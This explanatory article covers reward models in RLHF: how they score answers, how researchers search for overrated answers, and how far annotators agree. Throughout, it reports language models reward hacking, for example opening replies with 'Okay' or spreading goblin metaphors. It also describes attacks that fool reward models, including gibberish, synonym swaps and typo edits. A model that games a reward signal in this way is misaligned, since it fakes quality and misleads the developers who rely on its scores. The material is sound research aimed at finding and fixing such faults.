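# Annotator disagreement and what counts as a low-quality answer when testing reward models

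## What does it mean for a reward model to overrate an answer?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that stands in for human approval. Developers train it on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reward models make mistakes, and researchers look for them by searching for bad answers that get high scores. Each finding depends on someone's judgement that the answer is bad, and people often disagree about this.

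Reward models of this kind are no longer used for all of training. In mathematics and programming, the standard method is now to have a computer check the answer directly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that models trained on human preferences remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and nobody can fully specify it. Judgments of quality are also hardest to obtain for this kind of work.

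### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, and an annotator (a person who compares or scores answers) says which is better. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, has an easy example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that it's about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". Few annotators would hesitate to choose the first. Lambert's *Lecture 8* has a harder pair, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different leading chatbot, with no right answer to check them against.

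*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of about 40,000 pairs of answers, collected by a team at the chipmaker Nvidia. The team took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to compare the answers independently. Each annotator chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The scale had no middle option, though annotators could reject both answers as invalid. The team then removed much of the disagreement before training reward models. It kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and averaged them. If even those three were more than two points apart, it discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. It kept pairs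 with an average of zero in the published dataset but did not use them to train reward models.

Most reward models turn such comparisons into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 3. The gap is 2, e^−2 is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88. The two scores thus amount to a forecast that an annotator would pick A about 88 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 0.4 gives about 60. Only the gap matters: scores of 105 and 103 would yield the same 88 percent, so a 5 has no meaning on its own and isn't a mark out of ten.

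To train the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice, and adjust the network to reduce it. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A and about 2.13 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, follows this procedure starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and calls the resulting score a "proxy metric" for quality.

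The reward model's score is a proxy. As Lambert points out, this one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen used for the comparison. The score also matches annotators' choices only loosely. The counselling reward model that Baldo and colleagues used, which was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations, matched the recorded preference in about 78 percent of test pairs. Some of the other 22 percent will be model errors, and some may be pairs on which psychologists would disagree, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

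### From a score to reward hacking

Once the reward model exists, its score becomes the training target. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Baldo and colleagues had the model write sixteen answers per prompt, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the sixteen and less likely if it scored below. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

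Suppose the reward model adds a little to the score of any reply that opens with "Okay", for no good reason. This hardly matters in ordinary use, since few replies open that way, but it matters a great deal in training. Among sixteen similar replies, those with "Okay" score slightly higher, so the next batch contains more of them, and the pattern repeats. Training reinforces a higher score whether it comes from a better answer or from a fault in the reward model, and exploiting the fault is often easier than improving the answer. The result is called reward hacking, in which the score being optimised rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that strong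 optimisation pushes the language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

The "Okay" case comes from a real experiment. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model for counselling on the reward model's score alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In a parallel run on story writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout, but the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. That benchmark uses an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. The decline also appeared when the researchers used two other judges.

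It is less obvious what was wrong with those replies than the falling benchmark suggests. Baldo and colleagues call it harmless to start a reply with "Okay", and see a problem only when most replies start that way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in a commercial product. It traces a spread of goblin and gremlin metaphors in ChatGPT's answers to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that the company audited, the signal tended to favour answers with one of the two words over answers to the same problem without them, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI remarks that a single little goblin "could be harmless, even charming". The harm lay in the pattern across many thousands of answers, so someone comparing two of them side by side might have found nothing to object to.

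### The two halves of an overrated answer

Most searches for faults do work side by side. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack on a reward model as successful when it produces one prompt and two answers such that

R(A) > R(B) while R_gold(A) < R_gold(B)

Here R is the score from the reward model under test, and "gold" is the field's term for whatever counts as the true verdict. "Reference standard" is a more neutral name, since in practice it may be a vote, an expert panel, a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria) or a stronger model. Answer A is overrated if the reward model ranks it above answer B but the reference standard ranks B above A.

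Anyone with a copy of the reward model can check the first condition by running it on both answers and comparing the scores. The second requires a judgment of quality, which the model's scores can't provide. Even the instructions for an LLM judge leave much of that judgment open. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) includes the instructions for the LLM judge it uses as its "oracle". The judge must consider accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality, find the best balance between information and readability, and return a 1 or a 2. It can't declare a tie, and the instructions don't specify how to weigh depth against conciseness.

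Some overrated answers are so clearly bad that recognizing them doesn't require a panel of annotators. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got a top-ranked reward model to score strings of meaningless text above answers from GPT-5.

### Three of five

In a less clear-cut case, a user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. Answer A is long, with an introduction, a numbered list with bold headings, and a closing tip. Answer B covers the main benefits in two plain sentences. Both are accurate. The reward model gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 3. As above, a gap of 2 means the model predicts that 88 percent of annotators would choose A. Of five annotators who compare the answers, three prefer B and two prefer A.

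The first condition holds. If the reference standard is a majority vote, the second holds too, and A is overrated. Is it also an exploit, meaning a real fault that training could turn into reward hacking?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges. The models chose the longer, padded version 60.1 percent of the time and the list-formatted version 89.5 percent of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. These results are consistent with a reward model giving a long answer an 88 percent chance of being preferred when it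 wins only two of five human votes.

But the same study gives A some support. The reward models conflicted with the human majority on list formatting in only about 15 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the five features, because people liked the lists too. In a sample of those reward models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two had structure. Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* that the average user prefers longer, more complete answers, but warns that length is the easiest surface feature to over-optimise. Bukharin and colleagues examined answers from a language model that had trained too long against a reward model. They found that many were of high quality, with small quirks such as excessive formatting, and not necessarily worse than ordinary answers. Answer A is both long and formatted, and the evidence on those two features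 conflicts. Two of the five people who read it agree with the reward model, and we can't tell from the scores or the vote whether they are mistaken.

### What hangs on the verdict

An overrated answer becomes a confirmed exploit once researchers have used a stated reference standard and decision rule to establish its lower quality. They report confirmed exploits as faults of a named reward model, and they compare reward models by how often a search for exploits succeeds against each one. In both uses, a wrong confirmation makes a model look worse than it is, though others can dispute it later.

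Retraining is the more serious use. In a method called adversarial training, Bukharin and colleagues add around 1,000 of the answers they found to the original preference data, each as the rejected half of a new pair, and train the reward model again. If the exercise example were included, the new pair would record that B beats A. At the current scores that pair has the large loss, 2.13, so training would lower A's score and raise B's, and probably change the scores of similar answers. The label would leave out the two annotators who preferred A, and the preference of the other three would be treated as the correction of an error. A wider sample of annotators would make the result depend less on who happened to be chosen, but would not make it neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral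 "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developers sampled and combined the comparisons.

One such correction is rarely enough, so they tend to come in rounds. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the habits they had caught, added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and the language model trained on it exploited it through mostly different habits. Each further round requires more judgments about what is bad.

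Retraining a reward model to correct a fault it doesn't have can make it agree with people less. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected version always had the suspect feature. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting. The reward models had been choosing lists about as often as people did, and the retraining taught them to choose lists less.

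## How do searches for overrated answers confirm what they find?

A search can score as many candidate answers as its computing budget allows. Deciding which of the high scorers are bad is slower, and researchers rarely pay people to judge them all. Some use a larger reward model or an LLM judge instead, and some ask annotators about a small sample. Others construct the answers so that one of them ought to be worse, and don't check whether it is. How far to trust a reported find depends a good deal on which method they used.

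### A larger reward model as the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how hard one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. They found human comparisons too expensive, so they replaced the annotators with another reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on instruction following. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true quality of the result.

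Disagreement can't arise in this set-up because the higher-scoring answer won every time, even when the gap between the two scores was small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a small gap means a divided vote. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which would have restored some of the uncertainty, but the results were noisier.

In return they got a clean curve. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score of the chosen answers followed

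R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. The fall after the peak is informative too. If the small model's score were only the true score plus well-behaved random noise, picking high scorers would bring smaller gains than the scores promised, but it would never make the answers worse. Since they did get worse, the small models probably had faults of a more systematic kind.

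A simulated standard is enough for studying how reward models behave in general. The standard sets the true score, so the small model is wrong by definition whenever it rates an answer higher than that. A person might still not find the answer bad.

The method is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. In some runs they added noise by using the Bradley-Terry formula to decide at random which answer won, so the worse answer sometimes won when the two were close. Each answer still has one true score, and the simulated annotators differ only by chance, even though the noise resembles human disagreement. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues prove that if every answer is compared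 once with every other under such noise, the answer with the largest share of wins gets closer to the true best as the number of answers grows. Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily remove disagreement between people. If two in five readers prefer a long answer because they want the detail, about 200 out of 500 readers will prefer it.

A gold model can also score answers badly. For their simulations, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, Llama-Nemotron 70B, as the gold model. In another part of their work, they attacked the same model and found that it gives high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Aouad and colleagues used a later model from the same series as their gold model. This doesn't invalidate the simulations, which need only a fixed target for the small models to learn to match, but it limits what "true quality" means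 in them.

### The same finds before different judges

Bukharin and colleagues search by training a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above its usual level and a second reward model scores very low. Their standard criterion, opposite rankings by the target and the reference standard, turned out to be too easy to meet in simulation. Two nearly identical answers get nearly identical scores, and two models can then order them differently by chance. So the team added a strict criterion for an answer A:

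Z_R(A) > 0 and Z_gold(A) < −1.96

Each Z is the number of standard deviations by which A's score is above or below the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The target must score A above average, while the gold model must score it near the bottom. The paper describes this as the bottom 5 percent, though for a normal distribution the cut-off is nearer 2.5 percent.

The choice of criterion matters most for the weaker attacks. TextFooler, a comparison method that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded 18.8 percent of the time on test prompts by the standard criterion and never by the strict one. For answers from a language model trained too long against the reward model, the success rate fell from 7.6 percent to 1.3 percent. The team's own attack succeeded every time by either criterion. A long, accurate, over-formatted answer about the benefits of exercise could pass the standard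 criterion, but it would hardly rank in the bottom few percent of ordinary answers.

The strict criterion needs a score from the reference standard, and people comparing two answers don't give one. When Bukharin and colleagues moved from simulation to three leading reward models, with annotators and LLM judges as the reference, they used only the standard criterion. The overrated answers that matter in practice were therefore tested with this looser criterion, which counts a slightly worse answer the same as nonsense.

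Four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which attack had produced which answer, and they could call two answers similar in quality. The paper doesn't report how often the four agreed or how the team combined their four verdicts into one. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 405B, compared pairs of answers for a set of 128 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, and the team counted a preference only if it was the same both times. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge confirmed.

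| Target reward model | Attack | Annotators | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Trained attacker | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | Synonym swaps | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| | Over-optimised answers | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Trained attacker | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| | Synonym swaps | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| | Over-optimised answers | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B | Trained attacker | 79 | 76 | 82 |
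| | Synonym swaps | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| | Over-optimised answers | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The attacks on the Skywork model included answers that only repeated the prompt, and all three judges (the annotators, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 405B) confirmed nearly all of them. On Llama-Nemotron 70B, which overrates gibberish in long text, the attacks' success rate was 83, 71 or 24 percent, depending on the judge. With samples this small, the gap between the annotators and DeepSeek R1 could be chance, but the gap between the annotators and Llama 405B is far too large for that.

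Bukharin and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may undercount successful attacks because the attacks fool them too. This fits the Llama 405B result, since a garbled stretch in the middle of a long answer is easy to miss. But it doesn't explain the results for synonym swaps, where DeepSeek R1 confirmed about twice as many attacks as the annotators did, or more, against all three targets. Perhaps it was stricter about slightly wrong words that people overlooked. For the two weaker attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, it also put synonym swaps well ahead of over-optimised answers, while the annotators leaned the other way by a margin that could be chance. A researcher who used only one LLM judge could therefore have reported a different attack as the more dangerous.

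For the plainest failures, I see little need for anything more elaborate than this. An answer that only repeats the user's question is clearly bad without an agreement statistic to show it, although a single LLM judge can evidently miss some plain failures. The Nemotron 340B finds are less clear. That model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, which may be perfectly informative, and the annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on it. They confirmed only about one in five of the over-optimised answers, which the team itself thought were often no worse than ordinary ones. For finds like these, a reader would want to know whether the four annotators picked the same one in five.

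### Votes on controlled rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features such as padding and jargon rather than individual attacks. They had a language model add each feature to an answer and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten by the same model.

They report two numbers for each feature. Let m be 1 if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and 0 if not. Let h be 1 if the majority of three annotators prefers that version, and 0 if not. Over N pairs,

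skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model chooses the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. If people prefer the flattering answer in only the first 50 of 100 pairs, and the model prefers it in only the last 50, both have a skew of 50 percent and the miscalibration is 100 percent. The mismatch for flattery was milder in the study, where the reward models chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did but disagreed with the majority in 40.6 percent of pairs.

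Miscalibration is the relevant measure for overrated answers, and it averaged 39.4 percent but varied widely across the five features. The reward models chose lists very often, but so did people, and mostly in the same pairs. Judged by skew alone, list formatting would have looked like the worst of the five faults, although it was the feature on which models and people agreed most. On vagueness and jargon, the models conflicted with the majority of people more than 50 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. People preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9 percent of pairs, while the models chose it in 47.5 percent.

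For four of the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three annotators from the research platform Prolific vote on each pair. Annotators could declare a tie and were asked for a short written reason. As written, the formula for conflict sets h, the human judgment, to 0 when people see no difference, so a reward model that picks the flattering version of a tied pair counts as conflicting with them. Removing ties and three-way splits left 85 of the 100 flattery pairs and 89 of the length pairs.

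Many of the remaining majorities were narrow. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. For length the rate was 71.9 percent, which means that 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous verdicts and 75 had two-to-one verdicts. Suppose that two thirds of all annotators prefer the concise version of an answer. Three of them drawn at random will still produce a majority for the padded version in 7 cases out of 27, or about 26 percent. Some of the measured conflict over length is therefore probably due to chance in which annotators were drawn, although chance alone wouldn't explain why the models chose the padded version so much more often than people did (60.1 percent of pairs against 33.7).

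Agreement was highest for vagueness, where 56 of 98 verdicts were unanimous. Three of the paper's own authors did the judging, rather than strangers recruited online, because the questions were mostly about research on language processing and needed specialist knowledge. They had picked scientific questions because they thought a preference for vague answers there would be a clear flaw, and they may well be right. But since the same people defined the fault and confirmed it, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same rate among outsiders would be.

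The sample of 100 pairs also limits what the study can establish about repairs. Conflict over vagueness fell after retraining, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 36 points, so that improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Conflict over list formatting rose, but the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15. Retraining may have made the models worse on lists, but the sample is too small to tell.

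A vote of this kind is good evidence of a general tendency, such as these reward models overrating jargon. But adversarial training needs labels for individual pairs, which the vote does not reliably provide.

### Confirmation by assumption

Many searches find more answers than annotators could feasibly vote on, so researchers rely on an argument that the answers must be bad. Bukharin and colleagues do this when they move from measuring attacks to retraining. They keep the answers on which two reward models disagree far more than usual, and label them worse than an ordinary answer without asking annotators. They reason that answers so unlike the training data are unlikely to be good.

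In a simulated test of this idea, disagreement between the two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but had a strong negative correlation with it among answers from the trained attacker (−0.70). So strangeness is a fair sign of low quality among extreme answers but not among ordinary ones. Even among extreme answers, it isn't perfect. If an attack succeeded 83 percent of the time, as annotators judged it did against Llama-Nemotron 70B, about one in six new training pairs would have a label that the annotators didn't support.

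Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, classify an answer as low-quality based on how it was generated. They train a language model on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it writes the sort of answer annotators reject, and then steer it, word by word, towards whatever the reward model scores highly. They count the result as a reward model failure if it outscores the answer that annotators originally preferred. This requires each new answer to be unambiguously of the rejected kind, and their evidence is that it came from a model trained to write rejected answers.

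Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked how often the new answers still belonged to their intended class. Pathmanathan and Huang collected no new human labels, because of the cost, and suggest that further annotation could improve the data. Their two datasets are largely about safety, which makes class membership easier to check, because instructions for hurting someone remain harmful however the search rewords them. But one of the datasets also covers helpfulness, where "the sort of answer annotators reject" is a looser category. The reward models in this study matched the recorded preference in only 63 and 69 percent of test pairs. Some of the misses must be the models' fault, but rates that low make it hard to believe that the recorded preferences were all unambiguous.

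A more mechanical approach is to edit an answer that annotators have already rejected until it outscores the one they preferred. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allow up to 512 rounds of small edits, such as typing errors or swapped words, and count any such reversal as a success. They present this definition as an advantage because it doesn't depend on content, so nobody has to say what makes an answer undesirable. Against an ordinary reward model, typing errors and similar damage succeeded in 93.3 percent of cases.

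It is safe to presume that typing errors don't improve an answer, because they rarely do. The presumption is less safe for the attack in which a language model proposes replacement words that fit the context. That attack succeeded 99.3 percent of the time and needed about 49 rounds on average. Forty-nine plausible word changes can alter what an answer says and could even make a wrong answer right, for example by changing one digit in a sum. The success criterion doesn't check for this. This was also the attack that adversarial training hardly affected. After training against a mixture of attacks, success with typing errors fell to 62.7 percent, but success with plausible words fell only to 97.0 percent. The most likely explanation is that fluent edits are harder to defend against. But if some of the edited answers really had improved, a good reward model should raise their scores.

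In a cleaner test from the same study, Tamber and colleagues insert a random sentence from the web or Wikipedia into a good answer and check whether its score goes up. The score rose in 2.33 percent of cases, and in 0.03 percent after training. Almost nobody would argue that a stray sentence about something else improves an answer, so knowing how the answer was altered is enough to show that a higher score is wrong. However, the test covers only one rather crude fault, and it counts any rise in the score, even one too small to matter in training.

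*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a human preference. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, for instance that it "directly answers the question". It then tests the explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly. Opening a muddled reply with a plain statement that cattle can't fly raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving that statement away from the start of a better reply lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

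An explanation can pass both tests and still describe a good reason, as this one does. So He and colleagues treat a behaviour as a possible bias only if it came from a pair on which people preferred one answer and the reward model disagreed. The purely mechanical searches lack this safeguard, which excludes pairs where people had no preference. It doesn't exclude pairs decided by a narrow majority, such as three votes to two.

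The filter can also flag a behaviour that nobody objected to. People may have rejected an answer because it contained a mistake, while the reward model scored it highly for its confident tone. One of the six behaviours the team found in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B is "assertive decisiveness", which they illustrate by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". I doubt many annotators would call the second sentence low quality. The method establishes only that the reward model responds to such wording, and that it did so in a pair where people preferred the other answer.

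He and colleagues are more careful when they build training data. They add the suspect behaviour to an answer that people had already rejected, and keep the pair only if a separate call to GPT-4o confirms that the preferred answer is still better in substance and doesn't show the same behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, they started with 500 pairs for each of six behaviours, or 3,000 in total, and ended with 775. This drop suggests how much doubtful data a search could include if it edited rejected answers without rechecking them. However, the filters remove pairs for several reasons, including length, so the removed rewrites had not necessarily all become good answers.

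Tamber and colleagues use only prompts on which every reward model in the study already ranked the preferred answer first, and Pathmanathan and Huang start from the 5 percent of training pairs that their reward model fits best. In both cases the reward models agreed with the original annotators before any editing, so the starting verdict is probably sound. It usually still holds after an edit that involves typing errors, stray sentences or dangerous instructions. But people disagree about tone, length and emphasis, so when an edit changes those, presuming that the rejected answer is still worse comes close to assuming the result.

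### Answers with a key

When a question has a right answer, researchers can judge answers by correctness instead of preference. *BiasScope* (2026), a method for finding biases in LLM judges, uses a test set with objective correctness labels because subjective preferences would add noise to the measurements.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply the idea to length bias. They had a language model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each, checked the results, and kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the model pad the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the right solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

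None of the five reward models they tested did so. The oldest model showed the familiar bias towards padding, but several of the newer ones penalised it, because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. With those models, a short wrong solution could outscore a long right one. This is about as firm as a confirmed exploit can be, because the overrated answer is wrong and nobody has to decide whether long answers are better.

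The same restriction limits what the result covers. Fein and colleagues ask only that length not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, and they say explicitly that they aren't asking for indifference to length in general. In the exercise example, both answers are accurate, so an answer key can't determine whether the 477-word answer is better or worse than the 171-word one.

Their test of hedging runs into this limit directly. They propose that a reward model able to do the task should rank four versions of an answer in this order:

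right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The answer key settles the middle step, since a right answer should rank above a wrong one. It doesn't settle the last step, which rests on the view that a wrong answer does less harm if it expresses uncertainty. All five reward models reversed the order in that step, scoring the wrong answer higher without the hedge. Most people would probably call this a fault, but they would be relying on a view about honesty rather than on the answer key.

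## How often do people agree on which answer is better?

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so the reference standard has to come from people. The rate at which two annotators pick the same winner from a pair of answers is usually 60 to 75 percent, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random. Some published figures fall well outside this range, mostly because researchers count agreement differently and exclude different pairs.

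### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw agreement, the share of answer pairs on which two annotators pick the same answer. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average this share over every pair of annotators.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and agree on 63. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

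κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two annotators chose independently, each picking each option as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators agree 63 percent of the time and each picks the longer answer half the time, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.13/0.50, or 0.26. If they still agree 63 percent of the time but each picks the longer answer 80 percent of the time, p_e rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to −0.05/0.32, or about −0.16.

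The negative value means that the two annotators agree slightly less often than they would if each picked the longer answer at random 80 percent of the time. But both may sincerely prefer longer answers, and kappa counts agreement from that shared preference as chance. This happens only because the example records each verdict as "longer" or "shorter". Most studies shuffle the order of the answers and record "first answer" or "second answer", so each annotator's verdicts split about evenly and p_e stays near 0.50 regardless of any preference about length. Kappa is then roughly 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.26 for both pairs of annotators.

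Many studies also ask how strongly an annotator prefers an answer. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. Kappa equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. It is slightly awkward for finding overrated answers because it doesn't give extra weight to disagreement about which answer is better. On a scale with no tie option, two annotators who slightly prefer opposite answers count as no further apart than two who prefer the same answer, one slightly and one strongly.

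Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled verdicts, and it allows for annotators who saw only some of the items. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and alpha for groups in which some annotators don't. They advise against using percent agreement.

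Correcting for chance can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. In one such check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75 percent of the time, but chance alone would have given 97.77 percent, so kappa was −0.01. A low kappa can therefore mean that the verdicts varied little, even if annotators rarely disagreed. Choices between two answers shown in random order mostly avoid this problem. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators agreed on 72.1 percent of such choices and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, close to the 0.44 that the shortcut gives.

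### The early figures

Low agreement was a problem from the start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25 percent. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators only 46 percent of the time on summaries and 38 percent on a sentiment task.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs instead, with summaries of Reddit posts. Hired annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, and researchers did so 73 percent of the time on a subset of the data. Corrected for chance, these rates are about the same as 60 percent agreement with four options. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 percent on the easiest.

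*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The annotators who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening does not guarantee higher agreement.

The 63 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It is how often the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. How often the crowdworkers agreed with each other is unknown, because each prompt in the dataset went to only one of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes the same limitation in PRISM, another widely used dataset.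 In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new people judged Anthropic's pairs and matched the original label 59 percent of the time.

Agreement on today's comparisons may be lower than these figures, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's reward model matched 74 percent of preferences between answers from the company's earliest chatbot, 70 percent when the reward model had helped select the answers, and 67 percent for answers from chatbots trained with RLHF.

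### Recent datasets

The best evidence on everyday requests comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines individual annotators' verdicts from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously released only in aggregated form. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

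The table lists these figures with other recent ones, including those for direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), expert comparisons in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), and emotional conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026).

| Data | Task | Annotators per item | Agreement | Reported by |
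|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Open-ended requests | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Open-ended requests, each answer scored separately | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Open-ended requests, answers compared directly | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | Wang and colleagues |
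| HelpSteer3-Preference | General, science, code and multilingual requests | 3 to 5, closest three kept | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering | Wang and colleagues |
| Research reports | Long reports written by AI | 3 experts | 71.4% raw, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Anthropic's pairs, judged again | Chatbot conversations | Several | Krippendorff's alpha 0.25 | *Tracing How Annotators Think* |
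| AttuneBench | Emotional conversations | 3 | 49% to 63% raw, Cohen's kappa −0.02 to 0.23 | *AttuneBench* |

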